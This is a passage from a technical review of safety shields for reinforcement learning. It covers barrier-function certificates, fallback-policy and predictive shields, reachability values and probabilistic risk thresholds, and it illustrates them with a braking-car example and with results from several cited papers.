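A shield can rule out every later violation by checking only the next state if it is given enough states that are certain to be safe forever, such as those in which the car is standing still. It then relies on a certificate, which is a function or set that defines a condition the shield can check in one step. If the condition holds at every step, the system stays safe forever.

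### The induction behind every certificate

Let $C$ be a set of states with two properties:

- $C$ contains no violation states.
- From every state in $C$, at least one action keeps the agent in $C$, whatever the environment does.

If the agent starts in $C$ and the shield allows only actions that keep it there, the agent never runs out of allowed actions and never commits a violation, by the same induction used for the exact safe set. Control theorists call a set controlled invariant if every state in it has an action that keeps the agent in the set.

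The safe set is the largest set with both properties, but the induction works for any smaller set that has them too. A designer who can't compute the safe set can therefore look for a smaller set $C$ that is easier to describe, but the shield will then also block safe actions that lead out of $C$.

Designers often describe $C$ with a function $h$ that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. For the car, a suitable function is the distance left over after full braking:

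$$h(d,v) = d - \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

| Action | Change in $h$ for a moving car | Result at $(5,3)$, where $h=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | None | $2$ |
| Coast | Falls by $v$ | $-1$ |
| Accelerate | Falls by $2v+1$ | $-5$ |

The shield allows an action if $h$ is still at least 0 afterwards, so at $(5,3)$ it allows only braking. Both properties hold. If $h \geq 0$, then $d \geq 0$, so the car hasn't crashed. Braking never lowers $h$, so there is always an allowed action. This short proof covers roads of any length and cars of any top speed, whereas the backward algorithm has to go through the states one by one.

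### The right check on the wrong function

Many certificates also limit how fast $h$ may fall. In discrete time, the condition is

$$h(s') \geq (1-\beta)\,h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\beta$ is a number above 0 and at most 1. With $\beta = 1$, this is the check that $h$ stays at or above 0. A smaller $\beta$ makes the agent approach the edge of the set more gradually. At $(10,4)$, for example, $h$ is 4, and coasting to $(6,4)$ reduces it to 0. The car can still stop just as it touches the wall, so $\beta = 1$ allows coasting. With $\beta = 1/2$, the shield blocks it because $h$ would fall below 2.

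Now suppose the designer keeps $\beta = 1/2$ but uses the plain distance $d$ in place of $h$. The shield then forbids the distance from falling by more than half in one step. This lets the car accelerate from $(10,4)$ to $(5,5)$, since 5 is exactly half of 10. At speed 5, the car needs 10 cells to stop and has only 5, so a crash is unavoidable. The shield blocks every action only at the next step, when even braking would cut the distance from 5 to 1.

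A smaller $\beta$ only moves the failure to higher speeds. At any speed above $2/\beta$, there is some distance at which the car can still stop but the rule lets it accelerate into a state where it can't. With $\beta = 1$, the rule is the greedy shield.

The plain distance fails because it lacks the second property. The state $(5,5)$ satisfies $d \geq 0$, but no action there satisfies the condition for the next step. A one-step condition guarantees long-term safety only if someone has shown that the agent can meet it again from every state in the set.

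### Control barrier functions

Control engineers usually work in continuous time. The state $x$ changes at the rate $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the input, such as a braking command, $f$ describes how the system moves by itself and $g$ describes the input's effect. Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025), in *Braking within Barriers*, give the standard safety condition as

$$\dot h(x,u) \geq -\alpha(h(x))$$

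where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. On the edge of the set, $h$ is 0 and may not fall. Inside the set it may fall, but more slowly the closer it gets to 0. If $\alpha(h) = ah$ for a constant $a$, then $h$ can never drop below $h(0)e^{-at}$, so it stays positive if it starts positive. A function $h$ is a control barrier function if some available input meets this condition in every state of the set.

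The shield then picks the allowed input closest to the one the agent wants, $u_{\text{agent}}$:

$$\min_{u} \ \|u - u_{\text{agent}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \geq -\alpha(h(x)), \quad u_{\min} \leq u \leq u_{\max}$$

By the chain rule, $\dot h = \nabla h(x)\cdot(f(x)+g(x)u)$, which is linear in $u$. The problem is therefore a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve at every control step. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) combined such a constraint with a second constraint for achieving the task, and demonstrated the combination on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. The safety layer of Dalal and colleagues makes the same kind of correction, but it constrains the safety signal itself and does not require a proof that the limit can be met again at the next step.

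The choice of function matters here too. If $h$ is the distance to a wall, then $\dot h = -v$, and the braking command doesn't appear at all, because braking changes the speed first and the distance only later. The shield can see that the condition is failing but has no input that would repair it. With maximum deceleration $b$, a better choice is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v - \frac{v u}{b}$$

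Full braking, $u = -b$, makes $\dot h$ zero, so the car can meet the condition whenever $h \geq 0$.

### Weak brakes and limited inputs

That proof assumes that the brakes can deliver a deceleration of $b$. Suppose the designer assumed 5 metres per second squared, but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5. The car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, so $h = 10$. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the shield requires a deceleration of 2.5, which is the most the car can provide. After one second of braking at that rate, the car is about 31 metres from the wall at 17.5 metres per second, and the shield requires 4.8, which the car cannot provide. The crash was already unavoidable at 50 metres, because stopping on the wet road takes 80 metres.

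This failure can occur even with a perfect model if the designer ignores the input limits when choosing $h$. Gacsi and colleagues use a small system, $\dot x = x^3 + u$, in which $x$ must stay between $-1$ and 1 and the input between $-0.5$ and 0.75. The obvious choice, $h = 1 - x^2$, is nonnegative over the whole allowed range of $x$, but the states between about 0.794 and 1 are irrecoverable. There $x^3$ is more than 0.5, so $x$ keeps growing whatever the input.

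Suppose the agent always chooses an input of zero, $x$ starts at 0.5, and $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$. As $x$ drifts upward, the shield starts overriding the agent at about 0.63. When $x$ passes the point of no return at 0.794, the shield is applying an input of only $-0.38$. At about 0.84, no available input passes its check. Like the greedy shield, it acted too late even though stronger inputs were available. Gacsi and colleagues therefore distinguish the constraint set, where the user wants the system to stay, from a safe set, where the available inputs can keep the system.

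*Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems* (2024) also warns that a poorly chosen function can easily leave the quadratic program with no solution. When a general-purpose solver fails to return an answer, the failure doesn't show whether no allowed input exists or the solver didn't converge. In *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026) give an exact test for problems with one safety constraint and separate limits on each input. If a solution exists, their method finds it after at most $2n$ events for $n$ inputs. The test shows whether the shield has an allowed input now, but it doesn't guarantee that the shield will have one later.

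### Shields with a fallback policy

It is often hard to write down a suitable function but easy to name a fallback policy, such as braking, and a small set of states in which the fallback is certainly safe, such as standing still. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, builds a shield from these two ingredients. When the agent proposes an action, the shield

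1. simulates the action for one step,
2. simulates the fallback policy from the resulting state for up to $N$ steps,
3. approves the action if the simulated path reaches the known safe set without a violation, and
4. otherwise executes the fallback policy's action.

At $(5,3)$, with braking as the fallback, the shield approves braking and replaces coasting or accelerating with the brake.

Call a state covered if the fallback policy leads safely from it to the known safe set within $N$ steps. The proof shows that an agent that starts in a covered state stays in covered states:

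- If the shield approves the agent's action, the next state is covered, because that is what the shield checked.
- If the shield rejects it, the agent takes the first step of the fallback path from the current state. The rest of that path still leads safely to the known set, so the next state is covered too. If the agent is already in the known set, the fallback keeps it there.

So the fallback always gives the agent a safe option. The proof assumes a correct model and a deterministic environment. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to random disturbances.

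Unlike a short lookahead horizon $H$ in the previous section's $H$-step shield, a small $N$ makes Bastani's shield overcautious rather than unsafe, because the shield approves an action only if it finds a complete path to safety. If it runs out of time, it can reject the action. It also simulates a single path, so the computation grows only linearly with $N$.

Predictive safety filters replace the fixed fallback with a planner. At each step, an optimiser searches for a sequence of inputs that begins with the agent's action and ends in the known safe set. If it finds none, the system continues with the plan from the previous step. The rest of that plan is still valid, and once it ends, the system can stay in the known safe set. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility. A planner can find an escape that a fixed fallback would miss, but it has to solve an optimisation problem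 at every step. Bastani notes that earlier work on this approach concentrated on linear systems, for which that problem is tractable.

Barrier functions can use a fallback too. Gacsi and colleagues apply the barrier condition to the whole path the fallback would follow, and require the path to end in a known safe set. In the small system above, that set covers values of $x$ only up to about 0.22. With a four-second path, the certified region extends to about 0.79, just short of the true limit of 0.794. They check the path at 40 moments, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the time between them.

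Their main application is a car that brakes with its left and right wheels on surfaces of different grip, for example one side on ice. Braking as hard as possible on both sides makes the car spin. Braking both sides equally avoids this but lengthens the stopping distance. Their shield allows rotation and sideways slip up to fixed bounds, and in simulation it stops the car within a short distance. The method assumes an operating point at which the brakes aren't already at their limit, which here means the driver turns the wheel only slowly.

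### Reachability value functions

The third kind of certificate comes from a function that describes the safe set exactly. Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin that is negative in violation states and zero or positive elsewhere, such as the distance to the wall. The reachability value of a state is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \geq 0}\ g(s_t)$$

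where $\pi$ ranges over the agent's policies. If the environment can respond in several ways, $V$ assumes the worst response. A state belongs to the safe set exactly when $V(s) \geq 0$.

The function satisfies an equation much like the one that reinforcement learning uses for rewards:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{ g(s),\ \max_{a}\ \min_{s' \in \mathrm{Post}(s,a)} V(s') \right\}$$

The worst margin is either the present one or the worst margin still to come. Because this function takes the minimum of the two instead of adding up rewards as an ordinary value function does, a high margin at one step cannot make up for a violation at another.

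A program can solve the equation by starting with $V = g$ and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. For the car at $(5,5)$, the estimate starts at 5, the current distance, and then falls to 1, $-2$, $-4$ and $-5$. These are the distances the car would have after each step of full braking if the wall weren't there. After $k$ passes, the states with negative values are exactly those that the backward algorithm from the earlier section has marked by then. The final value for a moving car is $d - v(v-1)/2$, which is the function $h$ from the start of this section.

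A shield that uses $V$ allows an action if every possible next state has $V \geq 0$. This is the perfect filter in the theorem of Oh and colleagues, who describe it as least restrictive. The shield can also use $V$ to choose a fallback action, the one that leads to the next state with the highest value. This rule remains useful after a violation has become unavoidable. At $(2,3)$, for example, it still selects the brake.

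An exact $V$ is as hard to compute as the exact safe set, so systems with many dimensions need a learned approximation. An error in a learned $V$ can make a state look safe when a violation is already unavoidable, whereas an error in a fallback policy usually just makes the shield too cautious. This probably explains why only one of the two filters Oh and colleagues tested, the one that relied on a learned $V$, allowed violations.

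### The price of a weak fallback

A shield of this kind can keep the agent safe but restrict it far more than necessary. Suppose the car's shield simulates only three steps of braking. A car at speed 4 needs four steps to stop, so the shield never lets the car go faster than 3, even with a thousand cells of open road ahead.

Bastani shows the effect in a task where the agent must move a cart to the right while balancing a pole on it. The fallback combines a recovery policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that brings the system to rest with a simple controller that keeps the pole upright afterwards. With both parts and $N=100$, the shield kept every visited state safe, but the cart didn't travel as far as it did without a shield. When Bastani removed the recovery policy, the system was just as safe, but the cart barely moved because it couldn't leave the small region around its resting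 point.

The unshielded agent was also safe in episodes of 200 steps, the length it had trained on. In episodes of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe, while the shielded agent stayed safe throughout. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover this experiment, because Bastani verified the controller on a polynomial approximation of the physics.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) applies the same idea when the physics is unknown. The method still assumes that the designer has a fallback policy and a set of states in which that policy is safe. The shield learns the physics from experience with Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict the next state and estimate how uncertain the prediction is. Its simulation therefore produces a series of ellipsoids, each of which should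 contain the true state with high probability. The shield approves an action only if every ellipsoid is free of violations and the last one lies inside the known safe set.

If each step's check has at most an $\epsilon_t$ chance of error, the guarantee is that the chance of a violation over a whole run is at most the sum of $\epsilon_t$ over all steps. With $\epsilon_t = 0.0001$, that bound is 2% over 200 steps. (The paper's results table gives $\epsilon_t$ as 0.00001, but its bounds match 0.0001.) The proof also requires the model's uncertainty estimates to be accurate and the errors to be close to normally distributed.

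Across ten simulated tasks, with five runs each, the shielded agents were always safe at the end of training. Some violations occurred early in training, before the estimates were accurate. Even after training, the agents' policies remained unsafe without the shield.

The loss of reward varied greatly between tasks. On one version of the cart-pole task, the shielded agent earned a return of 31, while a method that limits expected cost earned 152 and was safe 98% of the time. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot meant to hop forward, the shield intervened at every step. The robot earned exactly 1,000 points, which is the bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, and nothing for moving. Goodall and Belardinelli explain that the result depends heavily on the fallback policy and the size of the certified set, and that finding large certified sets for such robots is still an open problem.

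A record of zero violations therefore means little without a measure of how often the shield took over. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) make this point in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, which considers robots that choose among several candidate actions. Their shield first removes every candidate that breaks a hard constraint, and a learned model can only rank the rest. If no candidate remains, the robot makes a certified stop, and if that isn't enough, it backs up, plans again or calls a person. They argue that researchers should report how often these fallbacks occur alongside the collision rate.

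### Short-sightedness about reward

Even with a good fallback, Bastani's shield may replace a rejected action with a poor one. If a robot is about to hit an obstacle, the shield makes it brake, even when it could safely steer around the obstacle and reach its goal. Unlike the greedy shield, Bastani's shield never approves an action without a path to lasting safety, but it selects replacements without accounting for their effect on later rewards.

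Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the loss as recovery regret:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[\,I(s)\,\big(V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi_{\text{fallback}}(s))\big)\big]$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 if the shield takes over in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. $V^*(s)$ is now the best return the agent could get from $s$, and $Q^*$ is the best return it could get if it first takes the fallback's action. The average is over the states the agent visits, with earlier states counting more.

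To reduce this regret, they add a planner to the shield. When the shield rejects an action, the planner searches for a sequence of $n$ steps that maximises

$$\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \gamma^i r(s_i,a_i) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

where $Q$ is the agent's own learned estimate of the rewards beyond the plan. Every state along the way must be one from which the fallback can still reach safety. The agent takes the first action of the plan, or the fallback's action if the planner finds nothing. It also records a large penalty for the action that the shield rejected. In training, it learns from the planner's actions, and its improved estimates in turn help the planner.

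The plan's length $n$ affects only the reward, because the fallback check guarantees safety for any $n$. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, with a planner that finds the best plan given enough computation, the regret shrinks at least as fast as $\gamma^n$. This bound is weak for short plans. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, five steps reduce it by only about 5%. The learned estimate $Q$ probably explains more of the benefit in practice.

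They tested plans of five steps on 13 tasks, with five runs of each. In five tasks nothing moves except the agent, and the two shields usually had little to do. The other eight combine four courses of moving obstacles with two kinds of robot, one that can accelerate in any direction and one that steers with two wheels. In the gate courses, the agent has to pass through openings in rotating walls around the goal. The table compares Bastani's shield with the version that plans:

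| Course and robot | Interventions per episode, fallback only | Interventions, with planner | Return, fallback only | Return, with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, free | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Single gate, free | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Double gates, free | 28.3 | 4.5 | 11.5 | 12.7 |
| Thick double gates, free | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
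| Single gate, two-wheeled | 7.4 | 3.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| Double gates, two-wheeled | 52.5 | 5.5 | 10.9 | 13.1 |
| Thick double gates, two-wheeled | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

Planning made the most difference where the original shield intervened often. On the course with thick double gates, that shield kept pushing the freely moving robot back out of the first gate, so the agent never learned what lay behind it. By the end of training, most runs still couldn't get past it. In many cases the number of interventions rose during training, as the agent developed a stronger preference for heading straight to the goal. Three standard learning methods without a shield did worse than agents with either shield. They had negative returns on all eight courses, because heavy penalties for collisions taught the agents to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

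Banerjee and colleagues report 76% fewer interventions. This matches the averages in their table, about 90 and 21 per episode, but their text gives 124.1 and 24.7. They also report a 29% higher return. Averaging their results over all 13 tasks gives a return 41% higher than the original shield's, which is equivalent to the original shield's return being 29% lower. Neither average means much, because the tasks score points differently.

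The planner needs a perfect model of a deterministic environment, and a plan of only one step did not work. The planner also took 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened, which would be slow for a real robot among moving obstacles. Banerjee and colleagues expect faster code to help.

### Replanning in a changed environment

*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) addresses the same problem in small grid worlds. The agent uses Dyna-Q, which keeps a table of learned action values and updates it from both real and simulated steps. The method assumes that the designer already has a safety controller, which lists actions that keep the agent safe in each state it covers. If the agent starts in one of those states, it never violates the rule, because every action passes through this controller before it takes effect.

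The new part chooses among the safe actions. If the agent's intended route might become unsafe within $N$ steps, the shield copies the nearby part of the table and updates it in simulation, taking its own corrections into account. The agent then acts on the updated values. Jin and colleagues show that these values converge to the optimal values if the learning settings are suitable, the model is complete, the environment doesn't change, and $N$ is large enough to cover everything the agent can reach.

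In the first test, Jin and colleagues trained an agent on an open grid and then blocked its usual route with obstacles. Without a shield, the agent collided with them. A shield that replaced unsafe actions with stopping kept the agent safe but left it standing in front of the obstacle forever. With the new shield and $N = 0$, it wandered in a loop. With $N = 1$, it found a way around, and its routes from several starting positions averaged 6% longer than the best possible ones. With $N = 2$, they were 5% longer, but computing each step took 1.8 seconds instead of 1.2. The remaining detours come from occasional random moves, which Jin and colleagues keep so that the agent can escape loops. All the shielded agents were equally safe, so the longer horizon improved only their routes.

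The simple stopping shield did better than the new shield with $N = 1$ in the second test, where a closed gate blocked the route until the third time step. The agent with the stopping shield waited and took the fastest possible route once the gate opened, while the new shield's routes were again about 6% longer than the best. But if the gate had stayed closed, the stopping shield would have left the agent waiting there indefinitely.

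Moving obstacles are harder because the shield has to allow for every move they might make. Jin and colleagues calculate that an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third step, more than half of their grid. A shield that must avoid all 25 has little room to plan a route, even though the obstacle will occupy only one of them.

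## When violations are a matter of probability

A moving obstacle that could be in any of 25 cells is usually much more likely to be in some than in others, but a worst-case shield has to avoid all 25. A shield that uses the probabilities can treat a likely collision differently from an unlikely one. The designer then has to decide how much risk the shield should accept.

Suppose the brakes of the car on the road to the wall are unreliable. Each time the agent brakes, they work with probability 0.9, and otherwise the car keeps its speed. In the worst-case game every moving car is now in a dangerous state, because the brakes could fail every time. The actual chance of a crash varies greatly, though. The table shows it for a car at speed 3 that brakes at every step:

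| Distance from the wall | Reliable brakes | Unreliable brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 cells | Crash is certain | 100% |
| 3 cells | Car can stop | 27.1% |
| 4 cells | Car can stop | 19.8% |
| 5 cells | Car can stop | 11.8% |
| 6 cells | Car can stop | 3.7% |
| 7 cells | Car can stop | 2.2% |

With reliable brakes, the agent can avoid a violation from 3 cells away but not from 2. With unreliable brakes, 2 cells is still too close, but the risk falls only gradually at greater distances, so the designer has to choose how much risk to accept.

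### The minimal violation probability

The percentages in the last column are minimal violation probabilities. Write $m_h(s)$ for the lowest probability of a violation within $h$ steps that any policy can achieve from state $s$. With no steps left, it is 1 in a violation state and 0 elsewhere. For longer horizons, a program computes it from the values for one step fewer:

$$m_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, m_{h-1}(s'), \qquad m_h(s) = \min_a m_h(s,a)$$

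where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. In violation states, $m_h$ stays at 1. The number $m_h(s,a)$ is the risk of action $a$ if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards.

At $(5,3)$, braking leads to $(3,2)$ with probability 0.9 and to $(2,3)$ with probability 0.1. From $(3,2)$ the risk over two more steps is 1%, and from $(2,3)$ it is 100%, so

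$$m_3(5,3) = 0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.109$$

The risk at $(5,3)$ is 0% over one step, 1% over two, 10.9% over three and 11.7% over four, and it levels off at 11.8%. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computation time grows only linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon.

The car's risk levels off because a car that has stopped is permanently safe. Many systems have no permanently safe state, and their risk over an infinite horizon is often 1 for every action. A shield with a fixed risk limit would then block every action, and a shield that compares actions would rate them all the same. Designers therefore choose a finite horizon, such as the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

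### Absolute and relative thresholds

A shield with an absolute threshold allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed limit $\lambda$:

$$m_h(s,a) \leq \lambda$$

A shield with a relative threshold compares the action with the safest one available. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* introduced this version, which allows an action if

$$\delta \cdot m_h(s,a) \leq m_h(s)$$

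for a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 1$, only the safest actions pass. With $\delta = 0.5$, an action may carry up to twice the lowest available risk, and with $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing.

The car shows where each rule goes wrong. Here $\lambda$ is 5%, $\delta$ is 0.5, and the horizon is long enough for the risks to level off:

| State | Brake | Coast | Accelerate | Absolute threshold allows | Relative threshold allows |
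|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(9,1)$ | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.02% | All three | Brake |
| $(7,3)$ | 2.2% | 19.8% | 100% | Brake | Brake |
| $(5,3)$ | 11.8% | 100% | 100% | Nothing | Brake |

The absolute threshold leaves no action at $(5,3)$, where even braking is over the limit. The relative threshold always leaves at least the safest action, which is why *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf et al., 2020) also uses it. But the relative threshold is far too strict at $(9,1)$, where it blocks coasting because braking is ten times safer, even though the risk of coasting is one in a billion. It also never lets a stationary car start, because standing still has no risk, and for any $\delta$ above 0 the shield then blocks every action that has some.

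The relative threshold can be too lenient in dangerous situations. If the safest action carries a 40% risk, $\delta = 0.5$ also allows an action with an 80% risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues instead allow a fixed margin above the lowest risk. This would let the car start and would exclude the 80% action, but it still sets no upper limit on the risk of allowed actions.

Relative thresholds have nonetheless worked well in games. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* reports the results of 300 training episodes of Pac-Man with a shield that looked ten steps ahead:

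| Maze size | Ghosts | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% |

The explanation given for the last two rows is that ten steps are too few to stop several ghosts from encircling the agent. Another possible reason is that the program calculated the risk from each ghost separately and then combined the results, which may underestimate the danger when escaping one ghost leads the agent towards another. In the two-player Snake game, Könighofer and colleagues used a horizon of 15 steps and updated the calculation whenever the other snake committed to a corridor. The shielded agent lost no games through collisions during training, and afterwards won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for an unshielded agent.

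These figures are not a limit on risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* warns that a sequence of bad choices may make a violation very likely, even if the shield allows each one.

### One risky action in four steps

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* examines this problem in a thought experiment. An agent repeatedly chooses between actions A and B, and the probability of a violation within four steps must not exceed 0.1. Any policy that takes B at most once meets this limit, as would be the case if A were harmless and B caused a violation 10% of the time. After the agent's first choice, the shield must decide whether to allow B in the second state.

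There are three possible rulings. The third column gives the probability of a violation over four steps for an agent that takes B whenever it can.

| Ruling | Times the agent takes B | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Allow B | Up to 4 | 34.4% |
| Allow B only if the agent has not taken it before | At most 1 | 10% |
| Never allow B | 0 | 0% |

The first ruling, which follows from the absolute threshold, is the usual one, and the review adopts it. After taking B, the agent could take A at every later step, so the lowest achievable risk is 10%, which is within the limit. But the shield gets the same result at every later step, so the agent can take B every time, like the two-action agent in the section on lookahead. Taking B four times gives a total risk of $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34.4%, more than three times the limit.

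The second ruling keeps to the limit, but the shield has to keep a record of what the agent did. The review argues that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they block actions because of past risks even when nothing went wrong. Whether the last objection holds depends on what the limit is meant to cover. After an agent survives one B, the next B is no more dangerous than the first. But a limit on the whole run also includes the runs that ended at the first B. If every surviving agent takes B once more, 19% of all runs end in a violation.

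The third ruling works in this example because A is always available and harmless. In other environments, refusing every action that adds risk can leave the agent with no permitted action, even though a safe policy exists.

### How accepted risks add up

A shield that judges each action only by that action's risk ignores the risk the agent has already taken. The total risk can be high even if the shield limits each action to a small risk. By the formula $1-(1-\lambda)^N$ from the section on lookahead, an agent that takes a 1% risk 100 times has about a 63% chance of at least one violation.

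To keep the total risk over 100 steps at 1%, the designer would have to lower the limit per step to about 0.01%. The shield would then block an action with a 0.5% risk, even if the agent took no other risks and so stayed well within the overall limit.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* describes another option, a shield that calculates each action's risk as if the agent will behave as dangerously as possible afterwards. If that risk is within the limit, the action is safe whatever the agent does next. In the thought experiment, however, this shield would block even A at the start, because an agent that takes A could still take B three times, for a total risk of 27.1%.

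Remembering past risks does better than either, but does not solve the problem completely. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield, even one that remembers everything, can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

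A coin toss illustrates their proof. Suppose the risk of a violation may be at most 50%. After the toss, the agent can take a harmless action or one that certainly causes a violation. A policy that takes the harmful action only after heads has a 50% risk, which is within the limit, and so does a policy that takes it only after tails. A shield that leaves both policies unchanged must allow the harmful action after both heads and tails. Because the shield can't observe what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way, it also lets through a policy that takes the harmful action every time, which always ends in a violation.

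Heck and colleagues therefore construct shields that give up one goal or the other. Their optimistic shield adds up how much each choice has raised the minimal violation probability, weighted by the chance of reaching the point where the agent made it. It allows an action as long as the total stays within the limit. In the A/B experiment, the first B adds 0.1, which uses up the whole limit. A second B would add $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, so the shield blocks it, which matches the second ruling. The shield never blocks a safe policy, but its total covers only the outcomes that have occurred. It therefore fails in the coin example, where the harmful action adds only $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ on each side of the coin and is allowed on both.

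The pessimistic shield assumes the agent will take the most dangerous actions everywhere else, until its choices have ruled out enough of the danger. This shield always keeps the agent within the limit. In the A/B experiment, it permits B only at the fourth step, after the agent has taken A three times. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a shield that allows only the safest ones, while the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

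Some safe shields fall between these extremes. For the coin, a shield could allow the harmful action after heads but not after tails. Heck and colleagues call such a shield saturated, because it can't permit any further policy without exceeding the limit. To approach a saturated shield, they start with a strict one and go through a log of agents' past choices. They permit each choice if the riskiest policy that the shield would then allow is still within the limit. The order matters because permitting a useless risk early can prevent the shield from allowing a useful one later.

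The shield can also learn from the agent's choices during operation, but it may change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, it would add the exception for whichever side the coin landed on, so it would never block a policy that always chose the harmful action. The built shields were safe and much more permissive than the pessimistic one, but they can need many recorded choices.

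### Carrying the remaining risk in the state

In the coin example, the shield lacks information that the agent could supply before the toss. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent plan how it will divide the permitted risk among the possible outcomes. They add a number $q$ to the state, which is the risk the agent may still take. It starts at the overall limit. Each time the agent acts, it also chooses a new value $q'(s')$ for every possible next state $s'$. The shield imposes two conditions:

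$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, q'(s') \leq q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q'(s') \geq \beta(s')$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper bound on the minimal violation probability from $s'$ with no limit on the number of steps. The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk on average than it has, and the second prevents it from entering a state with less remaining risk than it will need there. If the agent randomises between actions, the first condition applies to the mixture.

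For the coin, the agent can assign a remaining risk of 1 to heads and 0 to tails, or the other way round, but not 1 to both. In the A/B experiment, it starts with $q = 0.1$. If it takes B, the 10% chance of a violation uses up all of this risk ($0.1 \times 1$), so the remaining risk after surviving must be 0 and the agent can only take A from then on. If B had a risk of 1% instead of 10%, the agent could take it ten times in the whole run, but not eleven.

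The first theorem in the paper states that any policy that chooses its action and new risk values from the current state and $q$ keeps the probability of a violation within the overall limit. The proof amounts to showing that the chance of a violation within $n$ steps is never more than $q$:

- In a violation state, $\beta$ is 1, so $q$ is 1 too and the claim holds.
- In any other state, suppose the claim holds for $n-1$ steps. After the agent's next action, the chance of a violation in the remaining steps is at most $q'(s')$. The average of these values is at most $q$, so the claim also holds for $n$ steps.

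Since this is true for every $n$, it is true for the whole run, however long it is.

The theorem needs $\beta$ to be an upper bound, but the recursion for $m_h$ approaches the true risk from below. If a program stopped after two steps at $(5,3)$, it would compute a risk of 1% instead of 11.8%, and the agent could enter that state with far too little remaining risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which also computes values that approach the true risk from above. They also require every state to have an action after which the average of $\beta$ is no higher than before, so the agent always has an allowed action.

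A second theorem concerns reward. If $\beta$ is exact, the best policy in the enlarged environment earns as much as the best policy that respects the limit in the original one. If $\beta$ is only approximate, the reward approaches this optimum as $\beta$ becomes more accurate, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. The extra number in the state matters because, when an agent discounts later rewards but not later violations, the best policy may depend on more than the current state of the original environment.

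Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in six environments. One is a data buffer, and four are grid worlds with bombs or lava where the agent sometimes slips in a random direction. The sixth is a version of Pac-Man with one ghost, which required computing $\beta$ for more than 100,000 states. The limits on the probability of a violation ranged from 0.1% to 5% per episode. They combined the shield with PPO, a popular learning algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone and two algorithms that limit expected cost.

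The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. In the four grid worlds, it also reached the highest possible reward or came very close. The two cost-limiting algorithms also seemed to learn to stay within the limit, but neither found a good policy in every environment. PPO without a shield usually learned slightly faster than the shielded agent. It learned much faster in the two lava worlds because it took the direct route past the lava, while the shielded agent had to find a longer route.

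The guarantee makes the learning problem harder, because the state includes a continuous number and each action includes a risk value for every possible next state. An ordinary shield can work with any trained agent, but here the agent has to learn how to allocate its risk. The method also assumes that the probabilities relevant to safety are known, but in many applications they have to be estimated from data.

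### Counting every step separately

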